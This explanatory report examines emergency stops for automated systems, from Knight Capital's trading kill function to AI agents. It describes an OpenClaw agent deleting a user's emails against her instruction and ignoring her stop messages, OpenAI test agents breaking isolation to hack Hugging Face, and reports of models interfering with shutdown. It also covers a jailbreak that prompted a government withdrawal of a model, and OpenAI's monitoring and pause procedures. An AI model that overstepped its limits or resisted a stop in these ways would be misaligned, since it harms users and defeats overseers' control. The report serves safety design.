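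Once a year the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading. They would probably have exposed a monitor that slowed down under load, like Knight's. But Knight's fault might have exceeded the test load, since a runaway program can go above twice the normal peak. The requirement is also much weaker than a performance level, because the regulation sets no maximum failure rate for the kill function.

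The firm must also have a policy on using the kill function, train staff in its emergency arrangements, and review and test those arrangements annually.

Supervisors have recently paid more attention to the automatic checks than to the kill function. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms under the British version of the regulation. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten had adequate checks on outgoing orders. At many of them, an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's internal gateway. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for these controls, and some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA did not discuss the kill function in its published findings. It used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, with two of the ten, according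 to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a joint inspection that followed a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". The non-binding briefing advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after changing its "kill switch logic", and says a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

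The full text, which the Dutch regulator AFM also publishes, covers a fault almost identical to Knight's. Checking each child order separately is not enough, because a thousand small orders can all pass while their total far exceeds what the customer wanted. Firms are expected to compare the running total with the parent order, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot keep trading. Traders must not be able to override the fixed limits themselves.

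### Completed trades remain

Blocking a trading program's orders resembles a category 0 stop, and it takes effect faster than a stop on most machines because a program does not coast. But it does not by itself put the firm in a safe state. Knight still held $6.65 billion in positions after its last order. If prices had moved 1 per cent against both its long and short positions, it would have lost another $66.5 million, even with every server switched off.

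Getting out of such positions takes time. A firm that sells $3.5 billion of shares within minutes pushes their prices down and sells the last shares for much less than the first. If it sells slowly, it is exposed to other price movements for longer. Somebody has to decide how fast to sell, so the European regulation also requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. A kill function cannot do this alone. If it blocks every new order, it also blocks the sales that would reduce the risk, unless the firm has another way to trade.

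Cancelling the trades would take something away from the other party. According to the SEC, Knight's activity gave some market participants better prices than they would otherwise have had, and others worse ones. A participant who bought cheaply from Knight may have sold the shares minutes later, and cancelling the first trade would leave that participant owing shares. Exchanges therefore reserve cancellation for limited cases, such as clearly erroneous trades.

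### Stops from outside the firm

An exchange can stop trading even if the firm does nothing. The SEC's staff mention two mechanisms for individual shares. A circuit breaker pauses trading after a sharp price movement. The newer limit up-limit down mechanism prevents trades outside a price band that follows the recent market price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

These halts are an independent backup because they do not depend on the faulty firm's software or on its staff recognising the problem. But they respond to prices, and a program can lose a lot of money without moving any one price very far. The SEC found that 37 of the 154 stocks had moved by more than 10 per cent with Knight responsible for over half of the trading. A halt set at 10 per cent would probably have left many of the others trading. A halt also stops everyone else from trading the share,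 and the firm cannot sell what it bought by mistake until the halt ends.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires a trading venue to have a more precise tool, a kill function of its own that cancels one member's unexecuted orders. The venue may use it if the member asks because a technical problem, such as frozen systems, prevents it from deleting the orders itself. The venue may also use it if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the market operator or the regulator. The venue can cancel only orders in its own book, so a firm trading on ten venues may have to contact all ten.

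### How trading programs differ from AI agents

Knight's case supports putting the last check after the last component that can create an action, and this rule should hold for most software. Knight checked orders on their way into SMARS, and SMARS multiplied them afterwards. For an AI agent, a check on the user's instruction would have the same weakness, because the model and the host program can turn one harmless instruction into thousands of deletions.

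Such a check is easier to build for a trading program, which can do little except submit, change or cancel orders. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a limit of $2 million has a clear meaning. Every order also has to pass through a known gateway to reach an exchange. The controls at the gateway do not depend on why the program placed an order, so they apply equally when the decision comes from AI. ESMA notes that some firms already use generative AI and other machine learning to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention.

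An agent with access to email, files and a command line can take many more kinds of action than trading software, and they can't be added up in dollars. One deleted contract may matter more than 10,000 deleted drafts, so a simple count of deletions would be a poor limit. The command line may also let the agent reach a service without going through the intended check. A firm that has bought the wrong shares can usually sell them at a loss it can measure, but it has no comparable way to reverse an agent's mistaken email.

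## Stopping one AI agent on one computer: the inbox incident of February 2026

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The user runs its host program, called the Gateway, on their own computer and can send the assistant instructions from a phone through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her email. The agent started deleting messages, and she could not stop it from her phone.

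### What happened to the inbox

Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. She then told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In an explanation reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), she said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

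A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and both the conversation and the emails count towards that limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that when the limit is reached, compaction condenses the older text and can lose details. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, suggests that the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing with the toy inbox.

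Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, show the agent running commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked it what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the deletions continued. She ran to her Mac mini, the computer that hosted the agent, and stopped the agent by ending all the relevant processes (running programs). She later compared the dash to defusing a bomb. Fortune (2026) reports that her post drew close to 10 million views.

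Nobody has established how many emails she lost. Dataconomy reports over 200, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands. The Tom's Hardware headline states that the agent wiped the whole inbox.

The incident databases do not establish how many emails the agent deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number in the hundreds, but its text is marked as AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and it relies on a single Business Insider report. "Hundreds" is probably the safest reading. Some of the loss may have been temporary, because one command in the screenshots refers to moving messages to the trash, where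 Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

All of these accounts go back to Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer (2026) raises the possibility that none of it is real. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her claim that her messages did not work as a stop is the most important part of the story here, and also the easiest to check, because OpenClaw's code is public.

### Why the messages did not stop the agent

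OpenClaw already had a stop command. The host program compared a message with a short list before passing it to the model, and a match ended the current run. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made around the time of the incident, the old list contained "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A message matched only if it contained nothing else.

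| Yue's message | On the old list? | On the list after the February changes? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The old comparison ignored capital letters but not punctuation, so even "Stop!" would not have stopped the agent. One of the program's automated tests confirmed that "stop please" would not stop it either.

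People in a hurry often write what they would say aloud, which may explain why Yue never tried the word on its own, though PC Gamer finds that odd. The designer has to plan for this habit, as robot makers planned for how people react in an emergency with the three-position enabling device.

A message that did not match was added to the conversation. Under OpenClaw's current default, which *Command queue* calls steering, any running command finishes and the model then receives the message before its next decision. OpenClaw adopted this default only in April. Under an earlier default, ordinary messages waited until the whole run had ended. If Yue's agent worked that way, the model received nothing from her during the deletions, and reports that it "ignored" her are misleading.

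Steering would not necessarily have saved her inbox either. If a single command looped until every old email was gone, the model would receive "Do not do that" only after the last deletion. Even if the message arrived between two commands, it would share limited space with thousands of emails, and the model would still have to interpret it correctly. A stop should end the run in the host program, without depending on how the model interprets a message.

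OpenClaw responded with a February release that accepts stop commands with trailing punctuation, stop words in other languages and the exact sentence "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but the new phrases cover all three of her messages, and all three are on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Each phrase must still be the entire message, so "Stop deleting my email" would again go to the model.

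The strict matching prevents the agent from halting when a user writes something like "stop by the pharmacy and remind me about the prescription". But missing a real stop command can lose the user hundreds of emails, which is worse than a needless halt of a few seconds. While an agent is deleting things, the host program could reasonably pause on any message that contains a stop word and ask whether to continue.

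A separate button would be better than any list of phrases. OpenClaw's web control page has one that calls the abort function directly, but a messaging app gives the user only a text box for both conversation and emergencies.

Perez offers some evidence that this kind of gap is common. He had two language models code about 1,400 reported AI incidents and analyzed 1,213 of them. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to stop it. Yue had the right to stop her own agent, so her case fits the pattern.

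### The incident under ISO 13850

The phone and the Mac mini were two different emergency stops, and neither would pass the standard for machines.

| Rule in ISO 13850 | Messages from the phone | Ending the processes at the Mac mini |
|---|---|---|
| A single action starts the stop | Only with an exact phrase | No, Yue had to find and end several processes |
| The stop overrides other functions | Not with an unmatched message | Yes |
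| People can recognise the device | No, the user had to know the phrases | Only people who know the computer |
| People can reach it quickly | Yes | No, Yue had to run |
| People can tell what it stops | Only from the documentation | Fairly well, since everything ran on one computer |
| The stop stays in force until a reset | No, another message can start a new run | Yes, unless the computer restarts the program by itself |
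| The stop does not replace safeguards | An instruction in the chat was the main safeguard | The same |

Like an unplugged teach pendant, the phone gave no sign that its stop was not working. OpenClaw could prevent this confusion with little effort by having the host program confirm each stop it recognises, and the documentation does describe a reply to "/stop" that includes the number of sub-agents stopped. Users who see no such reply within a few seconds should know to try something else.

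A broken connection can also leave the agent running, whereas a broken wire stops the conveyor. According to *Command queue*, an accepted task can continue after the user's device disconnects. This is convenient for overnight work, but if the phone's battery dies, the agent keeps going and the user can't stop it from the phone.

The span of control is harder to see than on a packaging line. "/stop" ends the current run, clears the messages queued behind it and stops any sub-agents that the run has started. It does not necessarily end background processes. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to end those with a separate kill command, so stopping them again depends on the model. If the deletion loop had been running in the background, even the correct stop command might not have ended it.

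The command "openclaw gateway stop" is a wider stop that shuts down the host program. All Things How, a how-to site, says people often confuse the two commands. The widest stop at home is pulling the computer's plug, which is also the only one of these stops that a visitor could use without instructions.

After the incident, Yue first asked the agent what had happened. It replied that she had the "right to be upset" and added her rule to a memory file that survives compaction. ISO would put inspection first, while the machine is still stopped. Yue could have inspected the incident without running the agent, because OpenClaw keeps transcripts that users can open directly. The model's explanation is weaker evidence because it is based only on the text that remained after compaction.

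The more serious failure came before Yue sent any of the stop messages. Her instruction to wait and her orders to stop were both text for the model to process, so they could fail for the same reason. The memory file has the same weakness. A second OpenClaw monitoring the first, as some commenters suggested, could make the same mistake because it is the same software. Giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it would have been a safeguard outside the model, and her task required no more access than that.

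*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), to which Yue contributed, lists ten principles for managing AI agents. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, is first, and interruptibility is eighth. The list is not a ranking, but its order resembles the one used in machine design, where limiting hazards comes before adding an emergency stop.

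### When a stranger gives the stop command

An agent can also be too easy to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger's order to shut down. This seems consistent with ISO 13850, under which anyone near a dangerous machine may stop it.

On a factory floor, though, people have to be near the machine to press its stop button, which helps prevent needless stops. They can usually see the hazard and may be in danger from it. They can press only one button at a time, and colleagues can see them do it. A stranger who sends a stop message from another country may not see what the agent is doing, and can send the same message to 10,000 agents at no cost. If each needless stop costs the user €5, that is €50,000 of damage. An attacker could also stop an agent that monitors for break-ins just before breaking in.

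OpenClaw limits some shortcuts to approved senders and checks whether the person cancelling a task has permission. These checks keep strangers out, but they also exclude people with a good reason to stop the agent. For example, a customer who gets the same email from an agent every minute has no account on the user's computer and may not know who the user is.

One answer is to make the span of control depend on who requests the stop. Anyone who receives messages from the agent could stop further messages to themselves, since doing so by mistake would harm almost nobody. Anyone in the room with the computer could stop everything on it. Someone elsewhere would have to log in before stopping the whole agent, and the login would have to work within seconds on a phone. Only the owner or someone the owner appoints should be able to lift any of these stops.

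The shutdown in *Agents of Chaos* and the continued deletions in Yue's inbox have the same remedy. The host program should check who is asking for a stop and carry it out if that person is authorised. If the model decides whether to stop, a stranger may persuade it to while the owner fails to.

### The stop categories in software

Operating systems already have equivalents of the three stop categories. On Linux and macOS, a user or another program can send a process a signal, which is a short message that the operating system delivers.

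| Machine stop | Closest software equivalent | What the program can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Kill signal (SIGKILL) | Nothing | Unfinished work, and possibly other processes it started |
| Category 1 | Termination signal (SIGTERM), then the kill signal after a time limit | Finish a step and save its records | A tidy state if the program finishes in time |
| Category 2 | Suspend signal (SIGSTOP) | Nothing until someone resumes it | The whole program, frozen in memory |

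The Linux manual states that a program cannot catch, block or ignore the kill signal or the suspend signal. A program can ignore the termination signal, so that signal would not be an acceptable emergency stop without the time limit. A drive needs a timer for the same reason, in case the motor does not brake.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, sends a program a request to finish and forces it to end if it is still running after a time limit, which is 30 seconds by default according to the documentation. An agent that deletes 20 files a second and does not respond to the request would delete 600 more files in that time. A designer should base the limit on the longest step the agent has to complete, and block new deletions as soon as the stop begins.

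Killing a process does not automatically kill the processes it started, so a person at the computer may have to end several. Software that groups an agent's processes in advance can end them all with one action.

Suspension is the least like its machine equivalent, because no safety function monitors the standstill. The services the program was using keep running, its passwords remain valid, and another program with the right permissions can resume it with a single signal. Closing a laptop has a similar effect. *Command queue* notes that if the computer sleeps without losing the process, OpenClaw can continue its queue normally afterwards, so someone who closes the lid to stop the agent may restart the problem by opening it later.

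### Forty payments and thirty-nine records

Suppose an agent is paying 100 invoices. For each one it sends a payment request to the bank, waits for confirmation and then marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger. The user notices that some invoices look fraudulent and stops the agent. At that moment the bank has made 40 payments, but the ledger shows only 39.

If the user kills the program, the 40th invoice still appears unpaid in the ledger, and an agent that restarts from that ledger will pay it again. The stop is fast and prevents 60 further payments, but someone has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before anything restarts.

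If the user asks the program to finish and sets a limit of ten seconds, it can record the 40th payment, leaving 40 payments and 40 records. But a faulty program could use the ten seconds to make another 20 payments, at two a second. The designer can prevent this by cutting off the agent's access to the bank immediately while leaving its access to the ledger for the full ten seconds, much as a machine may keep its brake powered after the motor has lost its torque. If the ledger fails to respond, the result is 40 payments and 39 records, the same as with a kill.

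If the user suspends the program, the figures stay at 40 and 39, but the program still holds the missing entry in memory and can write it when it resumes. This works as long as nothing changes meanwhile. If an accountant sees the 40th invoice marked as unpaid and pays it by hand, the supplier receives the money twice. If the computer loses power, the entry held in memory is lost.

This example was simple because the bank had already confirmed payment 40. A kill is worse when it comes after the request has left the computer but before the confirmation arrives, because neither the program nor the ledger then shows whether the payment went through. Only the bank decides what happens to that request. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, part of the documentation for another agent program, lists network requests already sent among the limits of that program's emergency stop.

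Two common precautions deal with most of this. Before each payment, the program can save a checkpoint, such as a note on disk that it is about to pay invoice 40, so that whoever restarts it knows which payment to check. It can also attach a unique number to each payment request. If the same request arrives twice, the bank recognises the number and pays only once. Both precautions have to be in place before the stop, and the second works only if the bank supports it.

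OpenClaw shows how hard it is to restart an agent cleanly. If its host program stops before a queued message from one of OpenClaw's own apps enters the transcript, the message appears as interrupted after the restart, and the user has to send it again. This follows the machine safety rule that a reset must not cause a restart. But when OpenClaw itself aborts a stalled task, it may automatically try once to continue it, instructing the model not to repeat completed actions. The model can follow that instruction only if the transcript shows which actions it completed. If the task stalled after the bank made payment 40 but before the bank confirmed it, the transcript would not show that payment.

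The stop can also fail to prevent future payments. If the agent had already asked the bank to make ten of the remaining payments on Friday, killing the agent on Wednesday would leave those orders in place, and somebody would have to cancel them at the bank. Timed jobs in the host program may continue after "/stop", because the command covers one conversation and the jobs may run outside it. Access keys can stay valid after the program ends, and if a copy of a key exists anywhere else, only the service that issued the key can revoke it.

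### Undoing what the agent has done

When the user stops the agent, the bank has already paid 40 invoices, including the fraudulent ones. A firm like Knight Capital could sell its unwanted shares, but the user needs to get the money back from suppliers who may not want to return it.

Database researchers call such repairs compensating actions. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps and giving each step an action that makes up for it if a later one fails. A payment might be followed by a refund, and a hotel booking by a cancellation. Either the whole job finishes, or the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

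Edward Chang and Longling Geng apply this idea to language model agents in *SagaLLM* (2025), where the software records the steps and their dependencies outside the model's conversation. In Yue's case, such a record would have survived compaction. Yinfang Chen and colleagues use a related approach in *STRATUS* (2025), a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair makes the system worse, the agents undo it before trying another.

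An engineer can often restore a cloud system's earlier configuration exactly. Compensating actions in an office are usually less complete. A refund does not return the bank's fee, and a second email asking people to disregard the first does not make them forget it. The compensating action can also fail, for instance if the supplier has closed the account.

It therefore makes sense to sort an agent's tools by reversibility before the agent starts. Moving an email to the trash is reversible for a limited time, so the agent might be allowed to do it without asking. Permanently deleting an email or sending a message to a customer is irreversible, so the host program could require approval for these actions or delay them. Cancelling an email during a two-minute delay is easy and leaves nothing to compensate for.

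Somebody should also inspect the damage before anything is undone. If the agent that deleted the wrong emails restores them automatically, it may restore the wrong ones too, and overwrite the record of what it did.

### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent takes before a stop works depends on its speed and on three delays. As an invented example, suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. The user needs 20 seconds to notice, 5 seconds to give the command, and the command takes another 5 seconds to take effect:

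2 × (20 + 5 + 5) = 60 emails

| Change to the example | Emails deleted |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The stop takes effect at once | 50 |
| The user notices in 10 seconds instead of 20 | 40 |
| The agent deletes one email every two seconds | 15 |
| The host program asks for approval after 10 deletions | 10 |

Two thirds of the 60 emails are lost before the user notices anything, so even a perfect stop command would save only 10. An alert after the first few deletions would probably help more. Slowing the agent down also helps, and tidying an inbox rarely needs to run at two emails a second.

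A fixed limit is the only change in the table that still works if the user is asleep. It has to count emails rather than commands, because one command can delete a thousand emails. It also has to be in the host program or the email service, where compaction cannot remove it.

Yue's case was worse than the example because her command did not take effect at all. Her first and last messages were about three minutes apart. At two deletions a second, the agent would have deleted another 360 emails in that time. We do not know the agent's actual speed, but a user who trusts a stop command that does not work may lose more emails than one who goes straight to the computer.

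### Whether the agent is indifferent to being stopped

The standards for emergency stops assume that a machine does not change its behavior because it might be stopped. A worn brake may fail, but not because the machine has learned to avoid being stopped. Software that learns from experience can change its behavior in this way, even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose a learning program earns 5 points for each half of a shift and works equally well by day and by night. During the day, staff interrupt it halfway through every second shift, and it earns nothing for the second half. Nobody is there to stop it at night, so it averages 10 points per shift at night and 7.5 by day. If it treats the lost points as a result of working by day, it will learn to prefer the night.

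Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treated an interruption as temporarily replacing the program's chosen action, and asked which learning methods would still learn the behaviour that is best without interruptions. This depends on how a method estimates an action's value.

One standard method, Q-learning, adds the points just earned to the value of the best action available next. After half a day shift, the program has earned 5 points and could earn 5 more by continuing, so the total is 10 even if someone then interrupts it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next. The total is then 5 + 5 when the program continues and 5 + 0 when someone stops it, which averages 7.5. Interruptions therefore lower the day shift's value under Sarsa, which can lead the program to avoid that shift, but they don't under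 Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense and showed how to modify Sarsa so that it is too. The proof requires that interruptions still let the program try its different actions often enough.

The result shows that indifference can be a property of the learning method, which a designer can choose. It does not apply directly to an agent like Yue's, because a language model usually does not learn from interruptions while it is in use. Its developer may later train it on records of past tasks, and if the developer scores every stopped task as a failure, the training could reward behaviour that makes a stop less likely. Notes in a memory file can also change how the agent behaves after a stop, without any training.

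The proof also does not cover a model that works out from its instructions that it cannot finish a task if someone stops it. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The February deletions can be explained without such interference, because none of Yue's messages matched the list. Still, the possibility of interference is another reason to keep the stop, the time limit and the access keys in software that the agent cannot change. The designer then does not have to find out first whether the agent is indifferent to being stopped.

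## Stopping AI systems spread over many computers and owners

Summer Yue controlled the agent that was deleting her emails, the Mac mini it ran on and the email account, so she could stop the deletions herself once she reached the computer. In larger systems, one company develops the model, another rents out the computers, a third writes the program that uses the model, and a fourth runs the service where the agent makes changes. Each can halt its own part without knowing what the others are doing. In the summer of 2026, a government forced one such stop, and the victim of an attack carried out another.

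### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June

On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks.

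Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Accounts of the following hours differ. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat.

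The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the order and a day after Amazon's calls.

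Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the stop reached everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order required a span of control based on nationality, which nobody had built. The company could not collect and verify the passports of millions of users in an evening, just as an electrician cannot divide a packaging line's safety circuit in two during an emergency.

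A finer control might not have helped, though. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) relays a US official's account of a call that night between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the official, Amodei had realised the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is accurate, nationality was only the legal means of shutting the models down, and a company able to sort its users by nationality might have received a different order.

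Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that many could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report, and that all could reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report, also told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's findings. An administration official replied that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. The disagreement was partly about what to assess, since Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and the government was worried about the model behind it. The government published no specific finding that would let an outsider decide who was right.

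The withdrawal interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people and took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defence. Officials therefore could not act on a vague suspicion the way a worker beside a conveyor can.

### The staged return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found its first changes insufficient. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were good in general but wanted this gap closed.

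On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic says a new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Machine builders would recognise much of this. People investigated the cause, then changed a safeguard and tested it. A separate decision then allowed the restart, first for a small group of selected users. But nobody had written down beforehand what evidence would justify the stop or what would end it. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An executive order on AI from earlier that month did not provide a legal basis. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,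 but says this should be done under a statute with clear and fair rules.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale could work like the trip threshold of a safeguard, which a designer sets before anything goes wrong. However, the scale might be used to stop products made by the companies writing it, so a regulator should help set the thresholds.

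### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July

In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the investigation that Perez cites.

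The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchanges between the two companies from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, although the tests allow neither |
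| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the service, but the agents regain both messaging and internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
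| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that it already has, and realises whose agents they were |

Hugging Face's own security team and its defensive agents detected and stopped the intrusion, in part by revoking credentials, which worked even though nobody knew who owned the attacking agents. Perez calls withdrawing an agent's identity and authorisations a "hard stop", and reducing its permissions or its access to tools a "soft stop". Whoever runs the service under attack may be able to do either, which makes these the closest software equivalents to an emergency stop button within reach of the person in danger.

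But although Hugging Face knew about the attack, it could protect only its own servers, because it had no way to reach the computers the attack came from. From 13 to 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network, and they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI could have halted them at any time but did not know what they were doing. It halted the first tests eight days after code first ran on Hugging Face's servers, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

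OpenAI had missed a better opportunity at the beginning of the month. Its security staff blocked the weakness they had found and removed exposed credentials, and the company resumed the tests. The people leading the response did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages, although a different team had seen signs of it in late May. They had found the cause of the outage but not of the behaviour that led to it. ISO 13850's rule on looking for the reason for a stop before resetting would have helped only if the investigators had received the other team's observations.

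The repair also wiped the agents' messages. This helped for a few days because the agents lost their shared notes, but an investigator would want a copy of such records before they were deleted.

OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company's summary from the same day says they should have triggered one. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

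The agents also had no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. This resembles the normal stop that ISO 10218 requires on robots, because an easy way to end routine work prevents some emergencies. This training does not replace a stop outside the model. During the attack, some agents asked others to pause, but not all of them did.

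### OpenAI's new pause procedure

In August OpenAI described what it had changed. Monitoring software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and pages researchers and security engineers if the model does something misaligned or dangerous. After the most severe alerts, the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

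The procedure rightly stops the activity if the responders are still unsure after half an hour, so they do not have to prove that something is wrong. Knight Capital's staff had no such rule and kept trading while they looked for the fault.

A protective stop on a machine works in the opposite order. A light curtain stops the press first, and people find out afterwards whether a hand or a falling rag interrupted the beam. Under OpenAI's procedure, the activity can continue during the check, so a good deal can change before a responder has read the alert. If 1,200 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 216,000 actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent sent it a "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

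Automatic detection can probably give some warning, but not much. Perez cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 37 seconds of warning, which is ample time for a program to respond but hardly enough for an engineer.

The argument for having people review alerts before a run is paused is that false alarms would otherwise cause needless downtime. Suppose a monitor raises 20 severe alerts a day on one training run, 19 of them are false, and responders need ten minutes to dismiss each one. If every alert paused the run automatically, the false ones would leave it idle for more than three hours a day. Under OpenAI's procedure, the run would continue and the false alarms would only take up responders' time, though after a few weeks the responders would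 probably become less attentive.

A designer could avoid most of the lost time by stopping only some functions at first, as the gate of a robot cell does. Software could cut the agents' connections to other systems as soon as an alert arrives and let their calculations continue while someone checks the alert. Only runs that need those connections would lose time.

The 30-minute rule has another weakness. As OpenAI describes it, people carry out the pause, so the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. An easy fix would be a timer, like the one in a time-limited category 1 stop, that pauses the run after 30 minutes unless a responder has marked the alert as false.

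OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident, so this result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on the next one. The July tests ran without any of these monitors and without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' systems. The company later found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual host program and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Better safeguards might have prevented more harm than a faster stop would have.

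OpenAI quarantined the main model involved, paused some of its training, and required the new monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, other work was waiting for upgrades, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

The incident study by Perez, mentioned earlier, is an attempt to measure how stopping usually goes, which two dramatic cases cannot show. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, using questions Perez had fixed in advance, and he settled their disagreements by a set procedure. He excluded 187 reports in which AI was incidental to the harm. The other 1,213 divide as follows.

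| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 | 28% |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |
| The developer or user organisation withdrew the system | 76 | 6% |
| A public agency ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
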